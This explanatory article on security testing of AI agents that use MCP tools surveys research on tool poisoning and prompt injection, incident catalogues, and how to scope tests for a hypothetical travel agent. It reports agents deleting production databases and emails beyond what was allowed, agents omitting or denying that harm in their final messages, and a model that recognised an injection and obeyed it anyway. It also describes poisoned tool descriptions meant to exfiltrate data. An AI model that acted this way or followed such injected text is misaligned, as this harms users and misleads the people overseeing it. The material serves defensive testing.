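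These rates aren't comparable with those of *MCPTox*, because Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content, to decide whether an attack had worked. Their main results also average the rates for descriptions and responses, so they can't show which is more dangerous.

A second experiment by the same team is more useful to testers. The researchers asked three models directly whether a service was malicious, and all three recognised the plain attack every time. Yet when those models were working on a task, the same kind of attack had succeeded in 10%, 26% and 67% of trials. A model can evidently recognise an attack when asked about it and still follow it during a task, so asking the travel agent's model to review a new tool is no substitute for running the agent with that tool. The models also missed some of the disguised attacks when asked about them.

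### Three ways for a supplier to attack

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) compared three families of attack on agents that handle email, documents and cryptocurrency. The table gives an example of each for the travel agent.

| Attack family | What the attacker controls | Example for the travel agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-modal injection | Text inside an image | A scanned invoice that names a false address for the receipt | 38.7% |
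| Puppet attack | A malicious server that steers the agent towards a more powerful tool | A timetable server whose reply tells the agent to email the itinerary to a stranger | 34.5% |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description or list of inputs | A hotel tool whose description tells the agent to copy all bookings to an outside address | 22.6% |

Overall, attacks succeeded in 31.9% of the 2,579 completed runs. Hao and Tan counted an attack as successful only if the recorded tool calls linked the hostile text to a forbidden action, such as sending confidential text to the attacker. They ignored the agent's own account, since an agent can leave out or misdescribe the tools it used.

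Attacks that combined several hostile cues succeeded less often than simpler ones (27.3% against 36.5%), probably because more steps had to succeed. The ranking of the three attack families varied by model. Images worked best against GPT-4.1 mini (51.7%), while puppet attacks worked best against GPT-4.1 nano (40.7%). All four models tested came from OpenAI and date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

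The study's findings on repairs have held up better than the rest. Hao and Tan fixed the tool servers by adding lists of approved destinations, checks on sensitive inputs and better logs, which took an average of 27 lines of code per server. Their static analysis found 29 problems in the original servers and none in the repaired ones.

The live runs were less reassuring. The success rate of attacks fell from 33.3% to zero for the email agent and from 75% to 50% for the cryptocurrency agent, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for the document agent. That increase may be due to chance, since Hao and Tan list only 36 runs for each kind of agent. But half of the attacks on the cryptocurrency agent still worked after its code had passed every static check, so a clean scan of the tools doesn't show that the agent is safe.

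One repair did stop the attack in every run of a small test. The attacker's address appeared only in an image attachment, and the original agent sent its message to that address in all five runs. With the repaired server, the agent still read the image and sent a message each time, but never to the attacker. The travel firm could use the same method in `book_trip` by having the code reject any payee that isn't on an approved list. This check would work no matter which supplier's text had misled the model.

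### Results for 2026 models

The largest test of newer models ran from 22 to 24 July 2026. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent. Eleven were frameworks (ready-made orchestration code), and the other was OpenAI's plain interface.

Every agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, and to a malicious server written by the researchers. A shared folder contained a planted secret. A separate web server simulated the attacker's server and recorded whatever the agent sent to it.

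The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, but the rate varied widely by model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.4% for GPT-5.5. It was much higher for Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%) and Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%). The rule that more capable models are more vulnerable therefore no longer holds in general. Newer models aren't always safer either, since the previous Mistral Large had a rate of only 21.6%.

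Claude Sonnet 5 had a low failure rate, but in four of its ten failures it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted anyway. Testers who read only the agent's messages might record those four runs as successful defences.

The 22.9% also includes failures of varying severity. The planted secret reached the recording server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. In another 290, the agent only read a planted file. Most of the others involved a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing further.

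The framework made much less difference than the model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and no set-up checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI did better (16.6%) because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked malicious copies of legitimate tools before the model saw them. Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, so it would help but could not replace a live test.

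The researchers sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP development kit said the host should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, said its library should pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft said its AutoGen framework's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. These responses leave the operator to deal with the problem, as with MCP's local transport.

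In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) report much higher attack success rates for similar models. They ran 3,375 trials with 25 types of attack, using the same agent code with different models. Attacks through servers and tools succeeded 62.5% of the time on average. The rate was 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5 it was 61.8%, about five times that model's rate in the July test.

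The difference probably comes from the tests rather than from GPT-5.5. Birhan and colleagues used different attacks and had a language model judge the outcome for 15 of the 25 attack types. They also included attacks that the model cannot see, such as a malicious server that reports it has done its job while secretly opening a remote connection for the attacker. Even a perfectly cautious model could not refuse this, because nothing in the text it reads is suspicious. To stop such an attack, an operator has to limit what the server's program can do on the machine.

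*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tests tools that web pages offer to agents, found a similar split. In one set-up, a malicious tool only had to be present for the attack to work, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 called it every time, as older models had. Newer models often did better when the attack relied on the wording of a description. In one such condition, the attack's success rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6, but in another it rose from 30% to 50%.

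### Testing with a stand-in

In several of these experiments, the researchers wrote the hostile server themselves and attacked only their own agents. An operator can do the same, and could start with mcpvenom, the open-source test program that Shaikh and Montaruli published.

The travel firm's testers could write a small server that offers the same tools as the real mail server, and connect it to a copy of the agent. The copy should keep the real model, system prompt, skills and permissions, since any of these may affect the outcome, but use false credentials and a company account with no money in it. The test server could then return an email with hostile instructions, attach a scanned invoice with a false address, or offer a tool with a poisoned description. It could also work normally until somebody approves it, then change a tool's description the next day.

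The testers should decide in advance what counts as a failure, for example a booking for a stranger or a planted password that arrives at a server they control. They can check for these in the tool and shell logs. They also need control runs of the same tasks without hostile text, because a defence that stops every attack is useless to the firm if the agent can no longer book a hotel. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well their agents worked without an attack, so they can't tell whether the attack or the framework caused some runs to end in errors.

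One run per attack isn't enough. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, the overall success rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the verdict changed for 6.5% of the individual combinations. If the firm's testers try one attack 50 times and it always fails, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, because an attack with that rate would fail all 50 times about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

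If an attack succeeds, the testers can change one thing the firm controls and repeat the attack. They might require approval before each email or remove the command shell. Removing the shell stopped most of the attacks in the live test on ClawHub skills. For the GitHub attack, Invariant Labs suggests a rule limiting the agent to one repository per session. The agent could still read the hostile issue but could no longer carry private data from one repository to another.

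### What success rates leave out

The results depend on which attacks the researchers chose, and small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions that another team had written for tool responses and put them in tool descriptions. These instructions, which didn't say when the agent should act on them, succeeded 0.1% of the time against one Qwen3 model, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for *MCPTox*. If the travel firm's first ten attacks fail, the agent may be well protected, or the testers may have written poor attacks.

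Published attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from known techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A real attacker can try new wording until something works. Testers should therefore write some of their own attacks, based on the firm's tools and the way its employees phrase requests.

Some kinds of attack are missing from the standard tests. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compared three earlier benchmarks, including *MCPTox*, with a list of 23 attack methods. None of the three fully covered tools that change after approval, and none covered a server with a compromised dependency. These are the methods behind the postmark-mcp and LiteLLM attacks, so an operator would not have learned much about either from a good score on those benchmarks.

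An attack's success rate also applies only to the model and instructions tested. Almost every attack in *When the Manual Lies* succeeded against GPT-4o, but only 25.1% of the tool-poisoning attacks in Hao and Tan's study did. Eight of the 18 model names in the July test had no fixed version, so the same name may later refer to an updated model. The travel firm should therefore repeat its tests when it changes the system prompt, adds a tool or learns that the AI company has updated the model.

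These experiments don't measure how often an operator will encounter a hostile tool, because the researchers put one in every trial. The 22.9% is the chance of harm once the agent has connected to a malicious server. At that rate, if one server in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 4,400 would cause harm, and if one in ten were malicious, about one in 44 would. An operator can use a stand-in for a hostile tool to measure how often attacks succeed against its own agent, but it needs records of what has happened to other people's agents to estimate how often real suppliers turn hostile.

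## What incident catalogues show

Incident catalogues collect reports of agents that have caused harm or have been shown to be capable of it. Most only label the reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, also rebuilt many of the incidents offline to test whether the reported cause could have produced the harm. They call their system ROGUE-AI.

### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

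ROGUE-AI covers incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. It includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, but not attacks on research prototypes. Its own AI agents found 253 such incidents over six rounds of web searches.

Another agent then checked each record against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. It confirmed 168 records without changes and 76 after correcting a number, a date or a model name. It couldn't confirm seven, and it found that two contradicted their sources. In one of the two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

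Of the 244 verified incidents, the researchers kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. They left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did harm because its owner wanted it to.

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, vendors' evaluation environments for 30, and the "tool ecosystem" of MCP servers, skills and extensions for 28. Enterprise agents and browser agents account for 17 each. In July 2026, models under test at the UK AI Security Institute acted against people and organisations outside the tests, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The test environment must therefore be secured too.

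The most common cause, with 82 incidents, is what the researchers call an untrusted instruction, the cause behind prompt injection. In 27 incidents, the agent took a drastic step that a human process would have required somebody to confirm or limit. In another 27, it exceeded its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database or recipient. Malicious or altered components caused 21 incidents.

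Two language models from different companies assigned these labels to each incident, and a third model settled their disagreements on 134 incidents. One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the models about the attacker and the cause every time. That is a small sample. Even if one incident in ten had a wrong label, 30 random incidents would contain no errors about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

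The third model also relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real harm, without access to the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause. The counts of incidents with an attacker are therefore more reliable than the counts of causes.

### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

The attacks that researchers demonstrate look very different from the incidents that have harmed people.

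| | Demonstrated on a product | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
| Other attacks | 12 | 8 |
| No attacker | 1 | 62 |
| Total | 89 | 72 |

The other 38 incidents come from vendors' evaluations (28) and from attack campaigns described in threat reports (10).

In a typical incident without an attacker, the agent did what its user wanted but missed an ordinary hazard. Claude Code destroyed DataTalks.Club's live systems by running a routine command on the wrong target. An OpenClaw assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a similar mistake that put a rental management platform out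 of service for 30 hours.

The contrast arises partly because different people report different kinds of incident. Bounty programmes reward researchers for finding attacks, not ordinary mistakes. The owner of a deleted database soon notices and may complain in public, but someone whose agent has forwarded an invoice to a stranger may never find out. Data loss accounts for 32 of the 72 real incidents, and disclosed data for only 10. The split also excludes the ten attack campaigns, which would lower the share of incidents without an attacker from 86% to 76%.

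Two cases of prompt injection are therefore poor evidence that such attacks are rare. The 62 cases without an attacker are better evidence, because they show that harm without an attacker happens repeatedly. Even if the models had wrongly labelled six of them, the number of disagreements in the relabelling, 56 would remain. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with one rose from 50 to 59. Nobody knows how much of the increase comes from wider use of agents or more press coverage.

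### A second catalogue

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because people assigned or reviewed most of its labels. The researchers gathered 602 candidates and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One person labelled the records and another reviewed them all. The reviewer could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't measure independent agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

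In 81 of the records, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. Attacks and misuse account for 44 of these. Another 34 (42%) had no adversary, which is about half the share in ROGUE-AI. Part of the difference probably comes from differing definitions of an incident. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the website for this catalogue, groups misuse with attacks in the wild, so some of the 44 may involve criminals who used their own agents against other people. ROGUE-AI excludes such cases.

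The registry's numbers also depend heavily on a few sources. Enkrypt AI warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." The research site Embrace The Red supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Without them, the share with real harm would rise from 24% to 31%.

The same problem affects other collections. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's published reports, so the list mostly reflects what two organisations looked for and chose to publish.

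*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found 547 safety failures in the public bug reports for coding tools, and concluded that the most consequential occurred during ordinary tasks. This agrees with ROGUE-AI, but bug reports may undercount attacks, because users write them about tools that misbehave, and a victim of an attack might well report it elsewhere.

The true share of harm that occurs without an attacker could therefore be well below 86%. But even 42% would be too much for an operator to ignore, and a test of only attacks would miss that harm.

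### What 28 of 199 means

The 28 incidents in the tool ecosystem make up 14% of the ROGUE-AI catalogue. This category describes where the agent was working, not what went wrong, so the 14% is not the share of incidents caused by third-party components. Malicious or altered components caused 17 of the 28, nine were prompt injections, and two had other causes. Another four incidents with malicious or altered components are in the category for coding agents.

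Of the 199 incidents, 21 (11%) come from a component that was malicious or changed after approval. If "third-party" also includes hostile text from web pages and emails, the number rises to 103 (52%). A firm that installs a finished coding agent could also count most of the 67 coding incidents, since it wrote none of the agent.

Even the figure of 21 excludes suppliers' honest mistakes. The labelling rules limit this cause to components that are malicious or that somebody has altered, so a developer's careless mistake in a mail server would need a different label.

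The requirement that the agent's own action caused the harm excludes more cases. Read strictly, it would leave out the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious code ran when Python started and no agent had to make a decision. It would include a mail server that secretly copies messages, because the agent chooses to send the mail. A ClawHub skill with a fake prerequisite would count if the agent ran the installer, but arguably not if the user copied the command into a terminal, even though the travel firm would lose its passwords in both cases.

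The two labelling models agreed least on whether an agent's decision had caused the harm (a kappa of 0.65). The catalogue therefore probably undercounts harm from third-party components, though there is no good way to tell by how much.

Incident counts also don't reflect the size of the harm. Kumar and colleagues give a whole malware campaign one record, however many packages or victims it involves. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) treats hundreds of malicious ClawHub skills as one incident. One company's deleted database also counts as one. An operator that allocated testing days by these counts would give a single lost mailbox the same weight as an attack on thousands of machines.

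### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live production database of a customer, SaaStr. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

Wang and colleagues treat such a report as a claim about cause and effect, in this case that the agent destroyed live data because its development work shared a database with the live site. To test this, they built an offline copy of the situation with invented data. In it, the user asks the agent to repair a broken search function during a code freeze, when nobody may make changes. A project file explains that the tests and the live site share a database. The test program deletes and recreates one of the tables, so an agent that runs it to check a repair wipes 1,206 live records.

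The researchers then made a matched control, a second copy that is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. If agents lose live records only in the first copy, the shared database explains the difference. A program inspects the database after each run because, in other replications, the final messages from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6-luna often omitted or denied the harm.

The five models tested wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. The models differed a lot. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 repeated runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the records in one of three. The result shows that a shared database can turn a routine check into a deletion. The researchers didn't have Replit's logs, so they couldn't establish what happened inside its agent.

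### What the replications measured

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. Some controls weren't perfect matches, but a gap this large is strong evidence that the reported hazards matter.

The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. A replication counts as reproduced if harm occurs even once. If an agent had a 10% chance of making a mistake in each run, at least one of 15 runs would go wrong about 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The five models reproduced 57 of the 108 replications (53%) in the main runs, and older or weaker models reproduced another 23. A further 16 worked only after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had omitted. The 89% is therefore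 evidence that most of the reports are credible, but it is a poor measure of how often current agents fail.

Harm also varied with the type of incident.

| Type of incident | Replications | Harmful runs, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 49–73% |
| No attacker | 48 | 20–31% |
| Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection | 43 | 0–28% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than untrusted instructions for all five models, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was only one percentage point (29% against 28%). The comparison also leaves out malicious components. When all kinds of attack are included, three of the five models did worse with an attacker than without one.

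The low rate for prompt injection should also be read with some caution. Twelve replications of published attacks on real products caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. But the hostile text reached the model in just 108 of the 166 runs with a log, so some attacks failed without testing the model's resistance.

Malicious components were rare in the catalogue but very effective once installed. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 runs. It also sent mail in all 30 runs through a server that, much like postmark-mcp, added a hidden recipient. The mail result is weak evidence about the model, because any email it sent counted as harm.

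A technical check worked much better against a tool whose description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the host stored only the approved tool's name, and in none of 16 when it compared a hash of the description before each call.

The exact rates may not apply to finished products, because nearly all the replications used the researchers' own simple agent program. The researchers also ran ten cases of destructive actions in two products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code. Harm occurred in only one case, where both products, in every run, copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission first.

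### Tests without an attacker

Security testing should cover an agent's ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, because the same permissions limit the harm from both. A penetration tester could object that mistakes are a matter for quality control, since attackers are more persistent than accidents and testers who specialise in attacks may be expensive. But the travel firm's testers can reuse the copy of the agent that they set up for hostile tools to check whether it makes an expensive booking by mistake.

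The firm could copy the matched controls. Suppose its price limit is €200 a night and an employee needs a hotel in London. The hotel quotes £190, which is more than €200, in one version of the test and €190 in the other. If the agent books the room in both versions, it has probably ignored the currency. As with attacks, the testers should repeat both versions and check the payment record.

They also shouldn't assume that a written rule will prevent such mistakes. A further experiment took replications that each model had failed at least twice and changed one thing at a time. Repeating the rule in the user's message left harm in 67% to 80% of runs. Adding a note after each tool result that named both the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. As with unapproved payees, the travel firm would do better still to have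 `book_trip` enforce the rule, by converting the currency and rejecting any price over the limit.

Reports of other people's incidents could supply more such tests if they had enough detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) states that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom give the model's version, the system prompt or the tool output just before the harm. The travel firm should log all three so that, after a wrong booking, its testers can recreate the situation and check whether the fix works.

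## Drawing up a scope for one agent

Suppose the travel firm has hired a tester for ten days and now has to write down what she will examine. The mail server runs on its developer's own machine, and nobody has yet listed all the agent's parts. The firm should start with that list, because it can't decide whether to test a part it doesn't know about.

### What the inventory has to record

For ordinary packages, an agreed starting point is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a baseline for all software that the US cybersecurity agency published with agencies in other countries. One of those partners, ASD's ACSC (2026) in Australia, notes that AI systems and online services may need additional elements. In May, the G7 (2026) published a separate list of minimum elements for AI systems. That guidance is voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm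 Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the document is likely to change as AI develops.

Packages and models are only part of an agent. Chu proposes an agent bill of materials that also covers system prompts, the initial contents of memory, and the MCP servers an agent connects to. The entry for a server gives its permissions, such as the folders it may read or write, and optionally the date of the last security review. The travel firm should always fill in that date, because without it the firm can't tell from the list which parts have changed since their last review.

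*AgentFlow* describes a tool that recovers much of this from an agent's source code. The tool looks for the constructs that popular frameworks use to declare agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, and traces each name back to its definition. It then draws a graph of which parts belong to which agent, which parts can call others, and where data can flow. In the paper's example, one agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email if someone approves. A tester can see from the graph that text from a web page might reach the email tool, and that only the approval step could prevent this.

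The tool completed 98 of 100 sample projects and listed 2,295 components with 1,008 links between them. Trusera's competing tool listed 3,615 components but no links, and most of its entries were packages and models. Cisco's found 141 components and 22 links.

These totals measure how much each tool lists, not how accurate the lists are. Two of the researchers checked AgentFlow's lists against the source code, but the paper gives no error rate. The totals do suggest some gaps. The lists contain 565 tools and other capabilities but only 403 links between an agent and a capability, so at least 162 capabilities have no recorded agent. Some may be unused, and the analysis may have missed the links for others.

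The paper does give error rates for a related task, finding agents whose prompts can influence a dangerous tool. Of 100 reported cases, 73 were real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the prompt could influence the tool, but the tool was less dangerous than the analysis assumed. Among 100 agents that AgentFlow had not reported, the researchers found nine missed risks, some in programs that attach tools while they run. The travel agent's mail server can also add tools while the agent runs, so an inventory made from source code alone could be incomplete. AgentFlow covers only Python programs written with one of five frameworks, not finished products such as Claude Code.

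Hao and Tan's Semantic MCP-BOM is a more detailed format for MCP servers. It records each tool's description and inputs, and marks inputs that could redirect money or messages, such as a recipient's address. It also records whether a tool supplies private data or sends data out, and whether the server checks its inputs and keeps logs.

The researchers tested these fields on 24 cases, covering four kinds of flaw in each of six server versions. Half of the cases contained the flaw. An automatic check found all 12 but also flagged nine of the 12 sound cases. Flagging every case would have found the same flaws with only three more false alarms. Checks that used only component names or only input formats found nothing, but this proves little because the checker's rules required the fields that those checks left out.

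Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score from the fields:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted sum of the sensitive functions that a server offers, and control coverage is the share of that exposure protected by measures such as input checks or lists of approved recipients. Repairs to the document server left its exposure at 18 and raised its control coverage from 0.125 to 0.7, so its score fell from 15.75 to 5.4. Yet live attacks on this server succeeded more often after the repairs, possibly by chance. The researchers also chose the weights by hand, so the firm shouldn't use such a score to decide what to leave untested.

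A list of this kind shows what could happen, but finding out what the agent actually does requires a record of its runs. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) suggests recording, for each run, which skills the system offered to the model and which ones the model activated. This is useful because the agent may use only a small part of what is installed. If the logs show that the agent never activates a certain skill, the firm can delete it, which takes less work than testing it.

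The developers of a single agent could probably complete the inventory in a day by running a tool like AgentFlow, correcting its output by hand, and comparing the result with the logs.

### Matching the test to the part

Yang and colleagues' rule for choosing a test method is to use the least expensive one that can produce the evidence a finding needs. Their framework, AI-Infra-Guard, published in June 2026, applies this rule to four layers of an agent.

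The infrastructure layer uses fixed rules to identify a product and its version and look up known flaws. The framework has 1,443 rules for 75 products, including servers that companies use to run their own models. Yang and colleagues claim that false alarms are close to zero. But when the scanner can't read a product's version, it reports every flaw that might apply, so somebody has to check those alerts. The travel firm rents its model, so it would get little from this layer unless it hosts its own agent platform.

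To audit MCP servers and skills, the framework uses a language model that reads the code and descriptions and judges whether they match the component's stated purpose. This auditor can also call a live server's tools. Because it writes the attack itself, only the server's response counts as evidence. The material it examines may contain hostile instructions, so the framework requires it to treat that material as data and prevents it from opening files outside the project.

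One rule for auditing MCP servers is to drop or downgrade flaws that need local access, such as commands built from command-line arguments. The rule would be risky for skills, where the agent often fills in those arguments with outside text, so the firm's tester shouldn't apply it to the itinerary skill's scripts.

The framework tests an agent's behaviour by having a second agent talk to it over several turns. The attacking agent starts with harmless-looking requests, uses stronger methods only after a refusal, and stops looking for a type of flaw once it has found one example. This saves money, but the first attack that succeeds may not be the only one that would, so testers should resume the search after the firm has fixed the flaw. The framework also places its simulated hostile documents in the chat message. For the travel agent, sending hostile text as an email through a stand-in mail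 server would be more realistic.

Testing the model layer takes many trials, because one refusal is little evidence of how often a model refuses. The framework uses about 7,200 harmful prompts, on subjects such as weapons and privacy, and counts how often the model complies. These results wouldn't show the travel firm whether a hostile email can trigger a booking. The firm would learn more by repeating its own attacks on the complete agent.

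Yang and colleagues are describing their own product, and they report accuracy only for the skill scanner. On their benchmark of 5,520 cases, it found between 94.9% and 99.7% of the harmful skills, depending on the language model it used, and wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 18.7% of the others. It found a smaller share of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, which other researchers ran. For the other three layers, they count the rules, attacks and prompts but don't report how many flaws these find or miss. The case for matching methods to layers therefore rests mainly on argument, though the argument is good, because reading a skill's code can't show how a model will react to an email.

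Testing each layer separately can miss attacks that cross between layers. For example, an audit of the ClawHub skills' code would not have revealed the attacks that ran in the agent's shell. Yang and colleagues list cooperation between their layers as future work.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the scope of an audit by paths. A path runs from a point where outside text enters the agent to an operation that could do damage, and includes any guards on the way. The tool maps these paths from the agent's source code and configuration, writes an attack for each one, and tries it in a realistic conversation. On five popular open-source coding agents, it proposed about 70 paths and triggered a real vulnerability on 44, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. That is a good success rate, although nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the tool missed. The tool needs source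 code, so on the travel agent it could trace hostile text from an email to `book_trip` but couldn't examine the remote mail server's code.

### Four questions for each part

The firm can use both approaches by asking four questions about each part in the inventory:

1. May the tester attack it?
2. Can hostile input reach it, or could it be hostile itself?
3. What could it do with the agent's permissions?
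4. Can it change after the test?

Under the consent rules, the tester may attack the firm's own code and its copies of downloaded components, but needs permission to attack other people's servers.

Whether hostile input can reach a part depends on the path as well as on the part. Cui illustrates this with three tools that contain the same command-execution call. The first passes the agent's input to the call, the second replaces that input with a fixed value an attacker can't influence, and the third allows only values on a list. A scanner that looks only for the call would treat all three alike. If it is unclear whether input reaches a part, the firm should assume it does, because static analysis sometimes wrongly marks code as unreachable. A part that a stranger wrote may be harmful even without hostile input.

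A part's permissions matter more than its intended purpose. The itinerary skill is supposed to plan routes, but its script runs under the employee's account and can read whatever she can. Existing guards may not contain the damage. Cui found signs of a guard around only 12.9% of the sensitive operations in 67 agent projects, and notes that a visible guard may be incomplete.

Finally, a test result loses value if somebody else can change the part after the test, so the firm should record who can change each part and whether it would notice a change.

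Each part gets one of four treatments, depending on the answers. A part gets a full test if the tester may attack it, hostile input can reach it, and it could do serious harm. If a part could do serious harm but the tester may not attack it, she tests the connection to it with a stand-in. Vetting and monitoring suit parts whose main dangers show up in their origin, version or text. Anything else is excluded, and the scope records the reason and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

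### The finished scope

This illustrative table lists the command shell program separately from the permission to use it, because the firm controls only the permission.

| Part | May the tester attack it? | Can hostile input reach it? | Worst likely result | Can it change later? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Yes | Yes, all text passes through it | Runs a forbidden tool call | Only if the firm changes it | Full test |
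| System prompt | Yes | Yes, the model reads it alongside emails | The model ignores the firm's limits | Only if the firm changes it | Full test |
| `book_trip` | Yes | Yes, in its arguments | Spends the firm's money | Only if the firm changes it | Full test |
| Permission to use the shell | Yes | Yes, in commands the model writes | Leaks or deletes the employee's files | Only if the firm changes it | Full test |
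| Itinerary skill | Yes, the firm's copy | Yes, and it may be hostile | Runs an attacker's code | With each update the firm accepts | Full test |
| Memory | Yes | Yes, in saved text | Alters bookings weeks later | With every conversation | Full test |
| MCP mail server | Only with consent | Yes, and it may turn hostile | Leaks mail and misleads the model | At any time | Stand-in |
| Hosted model | Only through its interface | Yes, in everything it reads | Requests any available tool call | At any time | Stand-in |
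| Python packages | Yes, the installed copies | Sometimes, and an update may be hostile | Run an attacker's code | With each release the firm accepts | Vetting and monitoring |
| Prompt template | Yes, the firm's copy | Its author may have planted text | Misleads the model in every session | Only if the firm changes it | Vetting and monitoring |
| Shell program | Yes, the installed copy | Yes | Runs an attacker's command | With system updates | Recorded exclusion |

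The stand-in for the model is a short script that behaves like a model an attacker has completely deceived. It requests a booking for a stranger, a hotel above the price limit and a command that uploads files. If the firm's code carries out any of these requests, the tester has found a weakness that doesn't depend on which model the firm rents. She still needs the real model for the other live tests, which measure how often hostile text deceives it.

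A hijacked package could do more damage than `book_trip`, but the packages get lighter treatment because ten days of attacks on the agent probably wouldn't reveal a back door in one of them. Pinning package versions, waiting before adopting new releases and checking for public warnings are more likely to prevent or catch it.

If the scope excludes the shell program, the tester won't look for unknown flaws in that software, which millions of other people use. The firm's normal system updates cover the known flaws. The tester will still thoroughly test what the agent can do with the shell.

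A scope clause for this test might read as follows. It too is an illustration and not legal advice.

> The tester will work on a copy of the travel agent with false credentials and an account with no money in it. She may use any method against the orchestration code, system prompt, `book_trip`, shell permissions, memory and the firm's copy of the itinerary skill. She will replace the mail server with a stand-in that returns hostile emails, attachments and tool descriptions. In separate runs, she will replace the model with a script that requests forbidden actions. She may send test messages to the real model within the AI company's terms, but will not attack the servers of that company or of the mail server's developer. The firm will vet the Python packages and the prompt template. The test excludes unknown flaws in the shell program. The tester will report any run in which the agent makes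 an unauthorised booking, runs an outsider's command or sends planted data outside the firm, regardless of who wrote the part responsible or whether there was an attacker.

### When to test again

A new version number is the most obvious reason to retest a part, but a tool's results can also change without one. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a study that repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. In all ten checks from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave results that differed from the first ones, although no server's recorded version had changed. Some differences are harmless. For example, one tool reports current conditions, presumably the weather, and should give new answers. A changed result is therefore a reason to look at a tool again, but not enough reason to block it.

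The firm also can't rely on a registry to reveal changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers, notes that the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. A developer could therefore rewrite a description without the registry showing the change. *MCP-38* adds that current MCP clients don't warn users when a tool's definition changes. The firm can catch such changes itself with the hash check that worked in the incident replications.

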